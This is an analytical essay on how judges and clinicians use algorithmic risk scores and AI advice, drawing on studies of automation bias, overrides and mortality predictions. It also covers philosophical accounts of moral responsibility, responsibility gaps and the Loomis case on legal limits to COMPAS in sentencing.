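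Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, which covers more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, is more positive about jail time. It reports markedly less when judges relied on the tool, but also apparent discrimination against Black offenders. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. If low scores shortened some sentences and high scores lengthened others, low-risk offenders could have benefited without any fall in total jail time.

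Sometimes a judge agrees with the tool that a person is low risk but still has to send them to prison, for example because the local treatment programme has no places. *Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia, found that 42% of the people whom the tool rated low risk received an alternative sentence. Most judges who responded to the accompanying survey thought that the risk of reoffending should matter, but most also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment.

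Judges also sometimes follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction by studying Kentucky bail cases, only some of which came with an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that they made mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point out that the official recommendation was release.

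Elections also change the consequences of mistakes for judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, fits this pattern. It describes judges using scores strategically to deal with competing institutional pressures.

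### Automation bias, aversion and justified overrides

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when doing so would improve the decision. Whether an override is justified depends on the decision-maker's reasons at the time rather than on how the case turns out. Good reasons include a relevant fact the software lacked, or a legitimate aim, like mercy, that the prediction doesn't cover.

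A court that counts only overrides cannot tell which ones corrected errors and which introduced them. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 800 right and 200 wrong, and three judges each override 200 of them. Each case has only two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation produces the right decision.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Right decisions |
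|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Judge B | 40 | 160 | 680 |
| Judge C | 0 | 200 | 600 |

All three judges override 20% of the tool's recommendations. Judge A overrides every wrong recommendation and no others. Judge B overrides 20% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, which is no better than choosing cases at random. Judge B would have made more correct decisions, 800, by following the tool every time. Judge C accepts every wrong recommendation and overrides a quarter of the right ones, and so may suffer from both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

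Real judges seem to resemble Judge B more than Judge A. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were significantly less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges involving an adult victim. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. Both groups used facts that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used facts that mattered. The study covered 62 judges, so the better group had about six members, too few to say with confidence what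 makes a judge good at overriding the algorithm.

Judges need the power to override an algorithm because its data can be wrong or incomplete. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with simple rules. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the rules that worked well. The researchers checked a sample of these decisions against hearing records and arrest forms, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county or a detail of the case that the database did not record.

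Those would often be good grounds for an override. But individual circumstances can't explain all of the magistrates' decisions. Given similar cases, a magistrate reached similar outcomes 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Some overrides that judges attribute to the circumstances of a case may therefore reflect differences between judges.

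### Tools that nobody uses

Hardly any judge in Pennsylvania overrides the state's sentencing risk tool, because most ignore it. The state introduced the tool in July 2020, ten years after its legislature asked for one. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges and several probation officers and officials, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The state sentencing commission's first analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

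Algorithm aversion probably doesn't explain this, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this tool. After years of public opposition, the commission had removed its most contested parts, including the display of the score. A judge now sees the words "Additional Information" if the defendant is either low risk or high risk, without being told which. The message is a suggestion to order a background report, but each county already has its own customs for ordering them. Ignoring such advice may be sensible. Pruss approached 86 judges to get those 15, and suspects that the ones who agreed knew more about risk tools than most, so other judges may give the advice even less attention.

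In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had shown strong interest beforehand, and in a quiz the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Yet the defenders used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentencing.

Interviews suggested several reasons. The lawyers were busy and had settled routines, and doubted that the benefit was worth the trouble. Some distrusted software that lacked facts they knew about the client, even though its predictions were better than theirs, which is close to the usual definition of algorithm aversion. Others were troubled by ethical questions about the design. One such question might be what to do about biased judges. If a county's judges sentence Black defendants more harshly, an accurate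 forecast for a Black client will be higher, and a lawyer who relies on it may advise him to accept a worse plea deal.

Legal professionals' stated views on algorithms are a poor guide to how they use them. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including some judges. Many voiced misgivings about AI, but when forecasting whether someone would reoffend, they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to the same kind of advice from their peers or an experienced judge. For sentence lengths, they gave an algorithm's advice about as much weight as a judge's, and less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's. The cases were hypothetical, which probably made it easier to follow the advice.

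### Mortality predictions that prompt a conversation

Hospitals tried giving doctors calculated odds long before they had machine learning. In the American SUPPORT trial of 4,804 patients, published in 1995 as *A Controlled Trial to Improve Care for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients*, doctors of patients in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chances of surviving up to six months. A trained nurse also talked to patients and families about their wishes and told the doctors what they said. The intervention changed almost nothing. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier, and patients who died spent as long as before in intensive care, in a coma or on a ventilator.

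A more recent trial with a narrower aim had better results. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz and colleagues, 2020) covered 78 cancer clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania and their 14,607 patients. Groups of clinicians joined the programme in random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Software estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. Each clinician received a weekly email that listed high-risk patients with upcoming appointments and compared the clinician's record with colleagues'. Clinicians who had not opted out also received a text message on the day of the appointment, reminding them to talk with these patients about their goals and wishes.

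Such conversations took place at 1.3% of patient visits before the programme and 4.6% after it began. For high-risk patients, the rate rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. In a longer follow-up of 20,506 patients, published in 2023, the researchers also found that fewer of those who died had received cancer drugs near the end of life, 7.5% compared with 10.4%. Hospice use, intensive care use and deaths in hospital did not change significantly.

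The most important difference between the two trials may be what happened if a doctor did nothing. SUPPORT gave doctors information and left the next step to them, while the Pennsylvania programme made a conversation the default for certain patients on a certain day. The Pennsylvania trial therefore can't show how much the prediction itself contributed, because reminders about everyone with advanced cancer might have worked nearly as well.

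This was still a good use for an imperfect prediction. The clinicians' list included patients with a predicted risk of death as low as 10%, most of whom would live beyond the six months. That threshold would be far too low for a decision about stopping treatment, but here the worst result is a conversation that comes earlier than necessary. By the threshold formula, 10% is right if a needless conversation is one-ninth as bad as a missed one. An early conversation also happens while the patient can still answer. If a doctor had asked the woman in the coma about her wishes a year ago, her family would not have to interpret a remark about a nursing home.

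### Clinicians given wrong advice

The best way to test for automation bias is to give people advice known to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of sudden breathing failure (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. Advice from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

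Some clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. These images could have revealed the bias, but they did not significantly reduce the harm. Based on these figures, an AI model would do more harm than good if its advice were biased in more than about one case in five.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, which should have made them harder to mislead. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with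 84.9% for the others.

If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the doctors given planted errors scored about 23 points lower than the comparison group on the cases with those errors. That is a large difference after so much training. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice helping the comparison group rather than bad advice misleading the others. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how clinicians did without AI.

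Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, though less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
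| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups perform almost identically when the suggestions are correct. A hospital that checked its radiologists only while the software was working well could not tell which of them could catch the software's mistakes.

Even these figures can overstate automation bias, since some radiologists would have misread the difficult images anyway. Researchers can rule this out by recording a first opinion before showing the advice. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, with 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors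 larger.

### Why courts and clinics may differ

Some of the apparent difference between judges, who seem to resist software, and doctors, who seem to defer to it, probably comes from comparing daily work with experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the court evidence counts against over-reliance, but the court studies mostly followed real cases and ordinary advice of middling quality, while the medical experiments mostly used written cases or stored images and planted errors. Legal professionals also took plenty of advice from algorithms when Kennedy and colleagues gave them hypothetical cases. In the SUPPORT trial, doctors with real patients made about as little use of predictions as judges do.

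Some of the difference between judges and doctors is likely to be real. A PSA score condenses a few facts from a criminal record that the judge can usually read anyway, so it seldom surprises the judge, but a suggested diagnosis may be one the doctor had not thought of. Diagnostic software is also designed for the same task as the doctor, finding out what is wrong with the patient, whereas a judge has to consider blame, fairness and the law as well as risk. In many courts two lawyers are present and one of them usually has a reason to attack the score, while nobody in a radiology reading room has the job of challenging the software.

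Doctors and judges also differ in the feedback they get. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia may find out within days, when the antibiotics fail, and learn to be more careful with the software, but a judge who jails a harmless man never finds out that the man was harmless. The doctors of the woman in the coma are in the same position as the judge, because a mistaken prognosis can be self-fulfilling. No hospital could ethically plant false prognoses in real patients' records to see whether doctors notice. Evidence on decisions about patients like her will therefore have to come from simulated cases, or from asking doctors to write down their own prognosis before they see the software's.

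## When a person who took advice is morally responsible

A judge who jails a harmless man because of a misleading score causes harm, and so does a doctor who overrides good software and turns out to be wrong, but that doesn't settle whether either of them deserves blame.

### What responsibility requires

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve praise or blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) divides this knowledge into awareness of the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. A judge who jails the man arrested for burglary should know that the order will keep him locked up, that this is a serious wrong if he would have done no harm, how likely he is to offend if released, and what supervision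 the county could offer instead. Advice mostly affects what the judge believes about the consequences.

Control is harder to define. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt challenged the obvious test, which is whether the person could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells the story he used. Black wants Jones to do something, and can interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones seems likely to refuse. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible.

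John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that control depends on how the decision actually came about. The decision must come from a kind of thinking that would respond to good reasons for deciding differently. It needn't respond to every such reason, but its responses must follow an understandable pattern and take account of moral reasons. A hypnotised man fails this test because he would do the same thing whatever reasons anyone gave him.

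### The argument that advice removes responsibility

Advice can seem to defeat both conditions:

1. People are morally responsible for a decision only if they knew what bore on it and controlled it.
2. Someone who relies on advice that they can't check doesn't know what bears on the decision.
3. Someone under pressure to comply with advice doesn't control the decision.
4. So a judge or doctor who takes such advice under such pressure is responsible in name only.

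The first premise is widely accepted for blame, though not for every kind of responsibility. A hospital can require a doctor to explain a death and help prevent similar ones, even if the doctor did nothing wrong. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether people who haven't checked the advice lack knowledge, and whether people under pressure lack control.

### Advice that nobody can check

Doctors routinely act on information they can't check. When a laboratory reports that a patient's blood potassium is dangerously high, the doctor can't repeat the test at the bedside. But the doctor knows that the laboratory is usually right, and that blood cells bursting in the tube can produce a falsely high reading. This is enough to justify treating most patients at once, and it lets the doctor recognise when to ask for a second sample. Doctors rely on pathologists in much the same way.

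So the premise about knowledge is too strong. The doctor needs good reason to think the source is reliable, but need not be able to redo its work. A judge using a risk score should know which outcome it predicts, how often people with that score had the outcome, and which important facts it leaves out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses American risk scores as an example of computers limiting what their users understand. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS showed that judges did not fully understand how the tool calculated its probabilities, partly because the formula was a trade secret. This secrecy is a problem, but a judge who knew the formula might still misread the result. For example, it would be a mistake to read the PSA's violence flag as meaning that a defendant will probably be violent, since most flagged people in New Mexico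 had no new violent arrest. Publishing the formula wouldn't correct that mistake, but an explanatory sentence beside the flag might.

Software also differs from a colleague because it can't be held responsible for its mistakes. A doctor can ask a pathologist how sure she is, and the pathologist is responsible for her own errors. If software gives wrong advice, either someone else is responsible or nobody is. A doctor who reasonably relied on it may have done nothing wrong, but someone may still owe the patient an explanation.

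Ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that causes such ignorance a "benighting act". Suppose a doctor skips a training session and so never learns that nobody tested a mortality score on cardiac arrest patients. If the doctor then relies on the score for the woman in the coma, ignorance is a poor defence.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that blame of this kind is rarer than people think. On their view, the doctor deserves blame for the later mistake only if skipping the session was itself blameworthy, which requires knowing at the time that it was wrong. If the doctor sincerely thought the session was pointless, blame would depend on an earlier fault behind that belief, and there might not be one. Critics reply that this excuses too many people, including a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. The argument has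 less force in hospitals than elsewhere, because employers can tell doctors plainly what they must learn before using a tool, so a doctor who skips compulsory training usually knows that it is wrong.

A person can be responsible for choosing to rely on advice even if they cannot check it. Judges and doctors decide how much weight to give the advice in a particular case, but most did not choose their county's risk tool or their hospital's software. Whoever bought it, or decided that staff should use it without local testing, is responsible for that choice.

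### Pressure comes in degrees

A doctor who must click "confirm" to override a recommendation is under some pressure to comply, but hardly enough to lose control of the decision. A doctor under stronger pressure would have a better excuse for complying.

| What happens to a doctor who overrides | How far it excuses following bad advice |
|---|---|
| One extra click | Hardly at all |
| Ten minutes of forms while patients wait | A little |
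| The doctor's name goes on a list of frequent overriders | Somewhat, if managers punish people on the list |
| The doctor is likely to lose the job | A good deal, but not for every harm |
| The software carries on regardless | Almost entirely, apart from a duty to object |

The excuse also depends on what is at stake. Fear of a manager might excuse a doctor for ordering a needless blood test, but it would not excuse withdrawing life support from a patient the doctor expects to wake.

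Lack of time can constrain a judge without any threat. A judge with 90 seconds for each hearing may be free to depart from the score but have no time to find a reason to do so. Whoever set the timetable then shares responsibility for the decisions, just as court leaders do when they make judges justify every departure from a computer's suggestion.

The argument succeeds in an extreme case where someone has no good reason to trust the advice, no fair chance to find out more and no practical way to refuse. Most judges and doctors are in a better position, so bad conditions usually reduce their responsibility without removing it.

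### Three decision-makers

Suppose a judge reads a burglary case file, decides to release the defendant and writes this down before looking at the AI's risk score, which turns out to favor release too. The score did not affect the decision, so the judge is as responsible for the release as if there had been no score.

Now suppose this judge is timid and would have followed the score whatever it recommended. Because it recommended release, the man would have been released even if the judge had first decided on jail. The case resembles Frankfurt's, and the judge is still responsible because the decision came from the judge's own reading of the file. One difference is that Black would have interfered with Jones, whereas giving in to a score is something the judge does. If the score had recommended jail and the judge had given in, the judge would be responsible for that change of mind, and the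 note written beforehand would show that the score prompted it.

A judge who always agrees with the advice may or may not control the decisions, as with the county whose judges never departed from a score. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, the judge controls a decision if a strong reason in the file would have changed it.

A judge who habitually signs whatever appears on the screen has little control over each decision at the moment of signing, but could have noticed the habit and stopped. The judge's blame for a needless jailing therefore comes from the habit. This implies that the judge was just as careless with the thousands of defendants for whom the score happened to be right. That seems correct, because the judge owed every defendant attention, and only luck determined which defendants were harmed. If the court created the habit by scheduling a hearing every 90 seconds, much of the blame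 belongs to the court.

**A doctor can be justified in overriding a system that is usually right.** Suppose software predicts that the woman in the coma will not wake, and 90% of such predictions are correct. Her doctor continues treatment because she still has sedatives in her blood, which can make a brain seem more damaged than it is, and the software doesn't account for them. Suppose also that leftover sedatives are six times as common among patients for whom the prediction is wrong as among those for whom it is right. The odds that she won't wake then fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60%. It is plainly reasonable to wait a few days for the drugs to clear, and the doctor has done nothing wrong even if the woman never wakes.

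Another doctor might override the same prediction out of dislike for computers. If that doctor's hunches are no better than chance, about nine in ten of the patients whose predictions are overridden will never wake, and their families will go through more days of false hope. This doctor is at fault even if the woman recovers.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should answer, though nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode and the man couldn't have controlled it.

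A machine that keeps learning after it is sold doesn't fit this scheme. Its manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do, and its owner never could. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly held responsible for what it does, and that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. In a footnote, he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Hospitals have since bought a lot of software for departments that already have experts. By Matthias's own reasoning, those experts could take responsibility for the results, but only if they actually verify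 them. His argument also fits some tools poorly. The PSA's points don't change while a court uses it, so its developers have not lost control of it in his sense.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that if a robot that chooses its own targets commits a war crime, its programmers may have been unable to foresee the crime, the officer who sent it couldn't control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because it must be possible to hold someone responsible for deaths in war. A judge with a risk score has more control than Sparrow's officer, because the judge decides after seeing the score and before anyone is harmed.

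In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and describes moral responsibility as "a dynamic and flexible process". On this view, when a harm has no obvious culprit, people should work out who should answer for it, as they have always had to do when their tools and institutions changed. This is a good reply to the claim that no one could ever be responsible, but it is less comforting to a patient's family if the hospital, the developer and the doctor each have a fair excuse.

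In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some are welcome. When every option involves a serious moral loss, he sees an advantage in letting machines take some of the burden of the choice from people. The daughter who must decide whether to stop her father's ventilator might be grateful for this. But such relief is safer for someone who has already thought hard about the choice than for a judge who would like to stop thinking about it. A judge's unease about jailing someone can be useful if it leads the judge to look at the file again.

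Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard for avoiding gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). "Meaningful human control" was already a slogan in debates about autonomous weapons, and they gave it two conditions, drawing on Fischer and Ravizza:

- **Tracking:** the people and software together must respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts.
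- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

A court fails the tracking condition if evidence that should lead to a man's release would not change the result. It fails the tracing condition if neither the judge nor anyone else involved understands the score. A judge's signature on the decision is not enough to meet either condition. *Moral control and ownership in AI systems* (2020), by Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar, makes the related point that designers can build systems that leave moral control with people, weaken it or prevent it.

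The standard's requirements are right for a whole system, but they are less useful for judging one person. A developer who understands the software can satisfy the tracing condition even if the judge doesn't understand it at all. The defendant would still have reason to complain, because the developer has never heard of him.

### The human who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish worries more about harms for which people blame the wrong person than about harms with nobody to blame. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed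 the operators' mistakes more than the automated systems that had confused them.

In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, Karen Yeung applied the idea to people who supervise automated decisions, calling them "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". Some researchers think doctors are moving into the same role. In 2025 Medical Economics quoted Christopher Myers of the Carey Business School as saying that expecting doctors to understand and apply AI perfectly on their own is "like expecting pilots to also design their own aircraft" in flight. His group wants hospitals to give doctors training, feedback and support.

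One person can be blamed for harm that many people helped cause. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died. The investigators, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, found software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a badly designed interface and inadequate follow-up of early reports. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because they were frequent and most had nothing to do with safety, so she missed the one that mattered. Saying that she ignored a warning would be accurate, but unfair without mentioning the other causes.

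Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. One response is to trace responsibility back to whoever made the underlying choice. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, imagines a nurse who follows hospital guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and the woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh holds the people who wrote them responsible, since the nurse's job was to follow them. The same reasoning applies to a county that writes a bad release matrix. The judge's position differs somewhat from the nurse's, because a judge's job includes departing from the matrix when the case calls for it.

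Both the county and the judge can be responsible for the same needless jailing, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide between them. If either could easily have prevented the harm, each may deserve as much blame as if they had acted alone. A developer who hid a known error is no less to blame because a careful doctor could have caught it, and a doctor who ignored the error when it was obvious is also to blame.

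### How responsible people feel, and whom they blame

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how much choice people need in order to feel responsible. They had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, an AI system left all six available, or only four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

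Participants then rated how responsible they were for that crash. Those with only one available action felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. Faas and colleagues give no effect sizes, but their test statistics imply that the number of actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in these ratings, which is large for a psychology experiment. It accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how responsible participants held the AI system, and had no significant effect on how they rated its developer. So participants without a choice mostly did not shift the responsibility to the AI system or its developer.

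The group with only one action could still reject it, much as a judge can refuse to sign, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. People apparently don't feel they have much of a choice when they can reject an action but have no workable alternative.

Nobody in any group could have prevented the last crash, yet people with two or more options felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice. A hospital or court could exploit this by adding a second option that no sensible person would pick. Staff might then accept blame for failures they could not have prevented, as Elish fears. Faas and colleagues also warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants were amateurs with a simulated drone, so professionals who know their options well may be harder to fool.

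How much people blame someone who received advice depends much more on what that person did with it than on whether it came from AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to an environmental cause, some of them after reading advice from a person or from GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each decision-maker, and they also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's).

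| Selfish choice after | Points spent on punishment | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 | – |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 | 37.8 |
| Selfish advice from AI | 4.33 | 35.7 |
| Unselfish advice from a person | 6.21 | 15.9 |
| Unselfish advice from AI | 6.03 | 16.6 |

Respondents gave people who followed AI advice slightly more of the responsibility than people who followed a human adviser, a difference of two points out of 100. This difference accounted for about 0.2% of the relevant variation in the answers, and the type of adviser made no difference to punishment. Whether the decision-maker had followed or defied the advice made a difference of about 20 points and accounted for about 21% of the variation. But following selfish advice reduced punishment by only about one point out of 20 compared with having no advice, an effect of about 2%.

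The participants who judged others' behaviour did not read the advice and knew only whether it was selfish. The scale also forced them to treat responsibility as a fixed amount. People who followed bad advice kept most of the blame, and people who behaved badly after ignoring good advice got more. Despite the study's limits, a doctor who overrides software that turns out to be right might also expect more blame, even if the override was sensible at the time. This gives cautious doctors a reason unrelated to the patient to follow the software.

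### Why a human should decide at all

If software makes better decisions, keeping a human in charge may seem to protect the human's role while leaving other people worse off. Software already does better at some tasks. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, since overtaken by newer models, listed the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases. A group of 20 doctors, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%.

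Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that even if software always reached the same conclusions as human experts, it would not give people what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a person. In a life-changing decision, she thinks, this respect requires someone who understands what the decision means for the affected person's life, accepts the decision as their own and communicates it. A judge who reads out a sentence chosen by a computer does none of this. She adds that the judge loses something too, because people who hand over their hardest decisions stop exercising the judgment that a self-governing society needs.

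Advisory software need not cause this loss, since a judge can consider a score and still take full ownership of the sentence. Susienka doubts that many will, given the pressure to conform. She also concedes that using AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer an AI judge. Her argument therefore supports a right to a human decision better than a rule that everyone must have one.

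UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make a more practical case for doctors. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and no answer is correct for everyone. They say the doctor's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the result. They add that this ownership is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out.

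The requirement to keep reasoning is persuasive, and it rules out the doctor who merely signs off on the advice. The benefit of having a stake is less clear. Parsons and Rodman are right that doctors who will answer for the result weigh the options differently, but not necessarily better. Fear of blame can lead a doctor to order tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. Judges seeking re-election also have a stake in their bail decisions, and they became more willing to detain people just before the vote.

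The strongest reply to both arguments is that worse outcomes also wrong people. Suppose judges would needlessly jail 200 of every 1,000 defendants, while software would needlessly jail 150 without any increase in crime. Keeping the judges would then mean needlessly jailing 50 more people. Those people have dignity too, and they might not feel respected just because a human thought seriously about their cases before making the wrong decision. Susienka can say that the other defendants lose something when software decides, but it is hard to believe that this loss usually outweighs weeks in jail.

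The reply is powerful when everyone agrees on what counts as an error, but much weaker when the disagreement is about values. If software predicts more accurately than any doctor whether the woman in the coma will wake, her doctors should be slow to replace its forecast with their own. But accuracy can't show whether waking to a life of dependence would be worth it to her. Someone willing to ask her sister, and to explain the answer to her sister afterwards, should still make that decision.

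## How the law assigns responsibility

The people the law holds responsible are often not those who deserve moral blame. A judge who needlessly jails the man arrested for burglary will almost never have to pay him, because American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial decisions. The man can instead challenge the decision itself. The family of the woman in the coma can sue her doctors or the hospital for money. So the law on court tools is mostly about how judges may use them, while much of the law on hospital tools is about who pays when a patient is harmed.

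### Loomis and the score that may not decide

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the dispute over false positives. He was rated high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his record while under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

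Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process. The formula was a trade secret, so he couldn't check its accuracy. The scores described groups, though he had a right to an individualized sentence. The formula also took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that Loomis could check the formula's inputs because they came from public records and his own answers. It said that using group data would have been a problem if the score had decided the sentence, but the judge had also considered other factors. It also found that including sex made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex as a reason for the sentence.

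The court did set limits. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the score be the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report containing the scores must warn that:

- the formula is secret, so nobody outside the company can see how it weighs each factor
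- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that the tool may rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often
- nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- its developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing

A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case objected that these warnings don't convey how serious the criticisms are. The complaint is fair, because a judge who reads that "some studies" raise questions can't tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. It would be more useful to tell the judge what share of people with that score were later arrested.

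### Whether an appeal court could tell the difference

Two judges might sentence men with identical files to six years. One might have settled on six years before reading the risk score, while the other had four years in mind and went up to six after seeing "high risk". If both explain the sentence by the seriousness of the offence and the man's record, an appeal court would read the same transcript in both cases, although the score added two years to only one of the sentences.

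At a later hearing, Loomis's judge said that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. That may well be true, but judges are poorly placed to know whether a score influenced them. The German lawyers whose sentences followed a roll of the dice, for example, presumably didn't think the dice had influenced them.

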